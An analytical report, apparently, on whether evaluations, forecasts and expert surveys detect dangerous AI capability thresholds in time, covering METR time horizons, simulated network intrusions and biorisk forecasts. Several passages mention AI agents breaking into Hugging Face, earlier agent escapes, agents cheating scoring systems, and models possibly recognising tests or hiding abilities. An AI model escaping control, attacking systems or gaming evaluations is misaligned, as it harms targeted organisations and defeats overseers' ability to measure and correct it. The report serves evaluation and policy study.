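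In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an American army base, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it. Officials had decided at the same time to make the vaccine and to use it. If they had stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread, they would have kept most of the protection with much less harm.

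The count of four in 88 undermines the claim that history is full of needless regulation, but it is not the false-alarm rate of early warnings. The list contains cases that critics chose to complain about. A warning that officials ignored and that came to nothing could not be counted as a false alarm. Unsettled cases could still turn out to be false alarms. To estimate the rate, someone would have to collect every serious warning in some field as it was made, then wait to see which came true.

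### Forgotten warnings and near misses

The same problem affects every row of the first table. People remember Molina and Rowland because they were right. Scientists who issued equally careful warnings about chemicals that turned out to be harmless are much harder to find. Boettiger and Hastings showed that studying only systems that collapsed makes statistical warning signs look reliable, and studying only famous disasters does the same for human warnings. The cases can show how a warning became a rule, but they can't be used to estimate how often warnings are right.

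The intervals between harm and rule also look short partly because histories of regulation are more likely to include disasters that led to a law than disasters that did not. Adding disasters with no legal response would lengthen the typical lag and weaken the impression that visible harm reliably prompts institutions to act.

A further difficulty is that the break-in at Hugging Face was, in part, a near miss. The agents broke into a real company, but the company stopped them, and there are no reports that anyone was hurt. In a 2012 study, Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened became more careful.

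The break-in could be read as reassuring, because Hugging Face's defences worked, or as alarming, because the next target could be a hospital. The earlier escapes had apparently reassured people more than they alarmed them, since neither the Mythos test in April nor the activity at OpenAI in May led anyone to stop the July tests. Congress and the states reacted only after another company had been attacked.

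## Tests of AI models: measuring the pace and the danger thresholds

Test results are dated, so hindsight distorts them less than it distorts case histories. Capability evaluations test what an AI model can do, including dangerous things. Evaluators use them to look for changes in the pace of progress and to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, the level of capability at which a developer or government has said stronger safeguards are needed. So far, evaluators have confirmed a change of pace only long after it began, and companies have added safeguards without knowing whether their models had crossed the threshold.

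### How METR measures a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group calculates a model's time horizon like this:

1. METR collects tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and estimates the time for tasks without reliable results.
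3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring system.
4. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for people.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has a simple form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × ln(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 at one hour and 1 to 4 at 16 hours. The odds are even at four hours, which is four times the shorter length and a quarter of the longer one, so the time horizon is four hours.

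The four hours refer to how long the task takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

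### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about one hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Over the same period, METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from about seven months to 3.6 months.

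The two estimates cover different periods and different tasks, so the fall does not show that progress became twice as fast during 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision of the task set, shows how much the choice of period and tasks matters.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
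| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, implies a slower pace than the 89 days METR had already calculated for models released since 2024. The figures therefore fit a shift to a faster pace around 2024 better than continued acceleration since then. But they are too imprecise to settle the matter, because replacing some of the tasks shortened the estimate for the period since 2023 by a fifth.

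Part of the shift may also come from the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model series that improved at a constant rate would seem to speed up as it passed through the easy range. Models passed through most of that range between 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes, and early 2025, when Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour. Fithian found that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, so this effect cannot explain the growth since then.

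The doubling time is more reliable than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for errors in the human timings. It found that the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. If every timing is too long by the same factor, so is every time horizon, and the growth rate doesn't change. An error that increased with task length would change the rate. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

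### When models outgrow the test

Evaluators can't tell how good a model is if it completes nearly everything they give it. METR's January revision more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, but only to 31, and METR had timed humans on just five of them. Claude Opus 4.6 was released soon afterwards, and with so few long tasks, METR could estimate its time horizon only roughly, at about 12 hours with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

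METR has since added longer tasks, but these are expensive to make. Having two people attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours each would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, not counting the time to design the tasks. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a task twice as long as the present horizon will be only moderately difficult for the best models within four months. Evaluators could therefore lose the ability to measure the pace of progress when it is fastest.

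### Whether the tasks resemble real work

METR chooses self-contained tasks with a clear measure of success, which most jobs lack. Professionals also know a project's history, whereas METR's human testers start without it, like new employees. In earlier work, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

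METR's November update included tasks that required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate and recognising a good argument are large parts of research, so these weaknesses matter for any forecast that AI will soon do research by itself.

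OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, gives figures on real research tasks that the company's researchers had handed to AI agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes the main results.

| Type of task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work, March 2026 | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work, October 2026 | 46% |
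| Four to eight hours of human work, March 2026 | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work, October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs, August to October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users, August to October | 25% |

The agents succeeded on slightly less than half of the tasks of two to four hours, so their 50% time horizon on this work was probably around three hours, about a ninth of the 27-hour horizon on METR's new tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success, where time horizons estimated from METR's measure are 33 times as long as those estimated from OpenAI's internal data. Naam adds that the internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. If so, the tests exaggerate how fast agents are improving at real research as well as how capable they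 are at it.

OpenAI cautions that its figures do not isolate changes in ability either, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents complete 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and never improve. If routine tasks rose from 26% to 72% of delegated tasks, the overall success rate would still rise from 23% to 46%, the same increase OpenAI reported. The figures could also understate improvement, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

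In an earlier post in September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. An intern that needs help can still be useful, so the announcement and the low rates of unaided success can both be accurate. The unaided rate matters more for whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration.

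The objection about realism applies less to cyberattacks, because an attacker can usually check immediately whether an attempt has worked, as METR's scoring program does. Tests may therefore be a better guide to the danger from hacking than to the automation of research.

### How long a change of pace takes to confirm

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether progress has sped up by comparing how well different curves predicted results that had not been used to fit them. Looking at a chart is a poor way to decide this, because a flexible curve can fit almost any set of past results. The researchers used four measures of ability: METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's general index, a combined mathematics index, and a coding benchmark called WeirdML. They tried eight curves on each, from a straight line, which means a constant pace, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity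 at a finite date.

They began with only the early results, enough to give each curve at least four or five data points. They fitted every curve, predicted the later results and measured the errors, then added one more result and repeated the process. Their main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead. A curve that only fitted the noise in the early data would predict later results badly and so rank lower in the comparison.

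Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and were improving two to three times as fast as ordinary models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, or because it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

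Several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. Epoch AI could therefore tell that the pace had increased but not whether it was still increasing, which anyone watching for self-sustaining AI research would need to know.

The confirmation also came late. The first reasoning models appeared in the second half of 2024, and Epoch AI published its test in April 2026. At least nine months before this more rigorous test, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted that the doubling time had "possibly" fallen to four months in 2024.

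A faster trend takes months to confirm because each measurement is imprecise. Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6. The time horizon then gains an extra 1/3.6 − 1/7 = 0.135 doublings a month over the old trend, so after six months it is about 1.75 times as long as the old trend predicted. But METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% interval whose upper end was 2.3 times the central value. With similar precision, it would take about nine months for a single measurement to distinguish the new trend from the old one. Measuring several models would shorten the wait if their errors were independent, but METR tests them on the same tasks.

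Epoch AI's method would take even longer. If a record-breaking model appears every two months, the first five such models after a change span eight months, and checking six-month predictions takes another six, for a total of 14 months. In the simple model of delayed control, a problem that doubles every 3.6 months becomes uncontrollable if the total delay exceeds about 5.2 months. A regulator who waited for statistical confirmation would use up that time before starting to respond.

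Evaluators with access to a company's private data can sometimes do better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark results on clearly defined tasks had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The faster pace began in October 2025, so even this assessment came about a year later. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the change, but it had no controlled experiment to separate the effect of AI from other causes. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

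### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A gradual trend gives little warning if dangerous abilities appear all at once. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that were absent in small models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the small models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could hardly add three-digit numbers, but accuracy jumped at that size.

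Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the apparent jumps in ability came from how the tests were scored. In a widely used collection of tests, over 92% of the abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly did so under two scoring methods, both of which give no credit for a near miss. If a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right with probability p succeeds with probability p¹⁰, so steady improvement in p can look like a sudden jump in the score.

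| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's underlying skill can improve smoothly while its score stays near zero for a long time and then jumps. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of these jumps became gradual slopes.

Later work supported parts of both positions. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that models did no better than guessing on some tests until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain point, even when scoring gave partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues showed the same year that extra training on a task can reveal some abilities early, which let them predict when an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. If a company's largest training run grew fourfold each year, this method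 would give about a year's notice, but only for abilities that somebody had thought to look for.

Scoring without partial credit is often the right way to measure danger, because an attack that fails at its last step has still failed. Recording partial progress as well can give testers a warning, because it improves smoothly while complete successes are still rare. If they count only complete successes, they will see nothing until shortly before those successes become common.

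### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, although it had not established that the model needed them. The relevant danger threshold was the ability to give significant help to people with basic scientific training who wanted to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one of Anthropic's trials, people drew up plans related to biological weapons, and those who used the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Anthropic said it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold, although it had been able to do so for earlier models.

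No acceptable test could have settled the question, because that would have meant letting people try to build a weapon. Evaluators have to rely on substitutes such as written plans and exam questions, which can't show whether the danger is real for models in a certain range of ability. Anthropic responded by requiring evidence of safety before it would leave out safeguards. Without that evidence, it added filters against dangerous requests and tightened security around the model's weights. These safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary, and the filters can block legitimate questions from biologists.

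OpenAI made a similar decision about cyberattacks in 2026. It rates a model "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of ability and had increased its testing of safeguards. In November, it launched the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and rated it Critical. If OpenAI had waited for this firmer evidence before acting, it would have released GPT-6 Astra with weaker protection.

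Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research has been harder to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers models that Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published this view 16 weeks later, on 5 November, after Anthropic had given it extensive private data. METR's uncertainty, even with that access, suggests that it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold even months afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company had also updated the threshold since its previous risk report, which makes the reports' conclusions harder to compare.

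### Eight months of simulated attacks

The AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks without human help. Its results from April to December 2026 are the clearest dated series of measurements for any dangerous ability. In the table, the April result comes from the AI Security Institute, the next three come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and the December result comes from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

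| Published | Model | Simulated network | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones (a company) | None |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Later in 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Later in 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower (an industrial plant) | 3 of 10 |
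| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (a hardened company) | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the models to find. In eight months, the best result rose from 3 successes in 10 on the easier kind of network to 12 in 12 on the harder kind. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

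Counting only complete successes makes the change look more sudden than it was. An attack on The Last Ones has 32 steps. Opus 4.6 never finished but completed 16 steps on average, and Mythos Preview averaged 22. If every step were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% would raise the chance of finishing from 3% to 72%. Real steps vary in difficulty and depend on one another, but the example shows why testers should publish average progress as well as the number of complete attacks.

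Tests by the security company Irregular, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also show a smaller jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra than Zero Energy does. Success on Irregular's "Hard" challenges rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category, "Elite". On Zero Energy, success rose from 0% to 100%. A government that had seen only the Zero Energy results might have concluded that an ability had appeared suddenly, and one that had seen only Irregular's might have underestimated the change.

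The December results do not show that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a real company. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covered models with their safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The absence of defenders is an important difference from real conditions, since Hugging Face's defenders stopped OpenAI's agents in July.

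Even the Institute underestimated how quickly the models would improve. It spent five months building the Zero Energy network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the network to hold out for much longer. The Institute had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the projection based on the shorter doubling time.

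The Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November but did not publish the results until 1 December, about two weeks after the model's release. OpenAI and the British government could have learned of the risk from the test in time to influence the release. The companies whose networks were at risk learned of the result only after the release.

### A verdict of low risk and the doubts behind it

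Testing for misalignment (aims or behaviour that a model's developers did not intend) is harder than testing for hacking ability. Breaking into a network proves that a model can do it, but a model that behaves well throughout a test may be well aligned or may have recognised that it was being tested. Newer models are also generally harder to monitor than older ones.

In October 2026, METR reviewed the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling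 out misalignment".

They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This matters more than the verdict, because if evaluators would have reported low risk whether the true risk was low or high, their report is no reason to think it was low. And if the risk is low because models have limited abilities, it may rise as they improve, even if their alignment stays the same.

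METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on a private version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, according to METR. Some examples missing from the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

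### What a failed attempt leaves open

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do that task under the test conditions. The result does not show whether safeguards and defenders would stop the same model outside the test, or whether anyone would try to use it that way. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the right tools, enough time or enough attempts.

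The number of attempts alone can determine whether a test detects a dangerous ability. A model that can carry out an attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten tests in a row, which testers could easily mistake for inability. An attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, provided that the attempts were independent and nobody noticed the early failures. Testers would need about 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one success. At $168 for a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run, those attempts would cost about $10,000, which a government can easily afford for one network but perhaps not for every model, network and set of tools.

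Tests can therefore give useful warning of an ability if someone has thought to test for it, models succeed partly before they succeed fully, and testers get access to the model in time. A rule requiring tests only before a public launch would not have covered the prototype mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, because it had not been released.

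## Forecasts and expert surveys: did people see the thresholds coming?

Forecasts can cover dangers that no test measures, and anyone can check forecasts with dates against what happened. Forecasters have mostly expected AI models to take longer to pass difficult tests than they did, and have sometimes expected larger effects than those that followed.

### A virology threshold in the wrong decade

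In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then estimated how that chance would change if AI models had reached certain abilities by early 2026. One such ability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes as 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work.

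In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best team of virologists. The median respondent expected that to happen after 2030. According to the study, the large increase in estimated risk led the researchers to check how models compared with virologists. By April 2025 they had found that OpenAI's o3, announced the previous December, already matched the best team.

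This is close to a direct observation of people recognising a threshold late. The experts judged the score dangerous before they knew that any model had reached it, so they did not set the threshold in hindsight. They also recorded when they expected a model to reach it. A government that relied on the median forecast would have planned its safeguards for the 2030s, even though the model was already public or only months from release.

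But although the experts misjudged when AI would achieve a test result, it is less clear that they misjudged when it would become dangerous. Their figure of 1.5% may also overstate how much the test score itself adds to the risk. Someone who expects the result in 2032 and is asked to imagine it in 2026 may conclude that AI is improving faster in every respect, and raise their risk estimate for that reason.

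### Novices in the laboratory

In a later trial that measured the danger more directly, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks and the necessary materials to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

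| Median forecast or result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to five successful novices without AI and four with it. Such small numbers cannot rule out a modest benefit from AI, but they are evidence against the large benefit that the median forecaster expected. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because experts forget how hard their routine work is for a beginner. But 17 people are too few to be sure that virologists in general forecast worse.

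Before they learned the trial's result, these forecasters put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, the same as the baseline in the earlier study. If crossing the virology threshold had raised the risk fivefold, their median should have been nearer 1.5%. The comparison is loose, because the people were different and the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, it suggests experts reacted much less to the event than the earlier group had said they would. After seeing the result, those who answered again lowered their median to 0.2%.

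Newer models know more about virology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the models it compares scores of 48% to 61% on a test about human pathogens, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert biologist answering questions in their own speciality. The report cautions that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A new trial would show whether those forecasts are also too low, but another knowledge test might not.

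### One year ahead

Forecasters did better over a single year. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was far from representative of experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

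| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

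The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly due to timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, people who had answered in the weeks before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was below 24%, so o3 passed it about a year early.

Outside the benchmarks, forecasters erred in both directions. The median forecaster expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The median forecaster also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

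Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. They were partly predicting how cautious the company would be. When OpenAI first applied the higher rating, in July 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

### Longer forecasts and the limits of a track record

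In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening that early, and experts in the field 8.6%. On three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results chances of 7% to 20%, and experts 21% to 44%.

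The same improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so it is fairer to count the superforecasters' errors as one large mistake about the pace of AI than as four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, their figures would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate new technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and one extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it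 beat the trend rule.

Forecasters who expect very fast AI progress have made the opposite error and overestimated its pace. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems that automate their own development within about two years. The AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, it had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. The project graded its own predictions, but it published each one with its result so that others could check them.

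Forecasters' accuracy over one to three years has not shown whose forecasts for 2040 to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected such machines later. Much of the disagreement about AI's dangers therefore concerns what high scores lead to, which better forecasts of those scores do not settle.

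### The expert panel and a Millennium Prize problem

The Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts every month, which should make such errors visible sooner. The panel has 339 members, including leading computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Between August and September 2025, 277 of them estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems with a $1 million prize each.

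LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports experts' estimates of the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less. On 8 September 2026, just under a year after the survey closed, OpenAI announced that its model had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that only one of the problems had been solved before.

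That single earlier solution may have influenced the experts too much. A forecast based only on the historical rate of one problem solved in 25 years would have been 9% for 2027, 19% for 2030 and 46% for 2040. The panel's medians for 2027 and 2030 were almost identical to these, as if AI would change nothing before 2030. Many of the doubters cited the slow historical rate. The more confident experts often cited a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind, who thought his company might solve one of the problems within a year and a half. A different company solved one 20 months after the remark.

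However, the experts were answering a slightly different question from the one the event settled. Under the forecasting rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviewed Dan Mayland, who had read the rules and therefore gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Mayland's 2% will earn a good score because the answer for 2027 will be "no", even though the breakthrough came in 2026. But it would have badly misled a government that read it as a statement about AI's ability.

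Forecasts on public sites were no closer. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and the question requires the AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

The panel also underestimated the pace of progress in software. In April and May 2026, its members forecast the longest task that a model would complete 80% of the time on METR's test by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median as 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

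The same experts expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2030. Their median forecasts imply that the time horizon would double about every seven months until the end of 2026, and about every three years after that. Some slowdown is possible, but one this abrupt needs an explanation. The experts may have started from the figure in front of them and adjusted it too little.

Their forecast of how much people would use AI has been more accurate so far. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from about 4.1% in November 2024. Steady growth between those figures would have given about 6% in May 2026, and the GenAI Adoption Tracker recorded 6.3% that month.

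### What a probability adds, and how wording can spoil it

A test can show that a model knows more virology than most virologists, but not how likely an epidemic is or how much a law would reduce that likelihood. The experts in the biological-risk study tried to estimate both. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, these measures would reduce expected deaths from 1,250 a year to 400.

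The precision is misleading, though, because the experts disagree so widely. In Parry and colleagues' survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more. For an outbreak that kills 100,000, that means at most 5 expected deaths a year according to the first group and at least 1,000 according to the second. The first group might see an expensive safeguard as wasteful, while the second might see it as overdue. Nobody can check these estimates soon, because a 2028 without an epidemic would fit 0.005% and 1% almost equally well.

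Careless wording can also misrepresent what forecasters believe. The panel's organisers described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panel members would choose each as the best match in 2030. They reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% for rapid progress while believing it had no chance. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), also objected that even the "slow" scenario described extremely capable AI. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised its report after criticism of how it had presented the answers.

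Forecasts without probabilities are even harder to judge. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. A 48% success rate would be excellent if the predictions were unlikely and poor if they were very likely, but the report does not give their probabilities.

### Officials and emergencies

Hardly any of these forecasters would have to respond to an AI emergency. For example, the panel's policy group in the Millennium Prize survey consisted of 97 think tank researchers. Simulation exercises are a more direct way to study whether officials would recognise an emergency.

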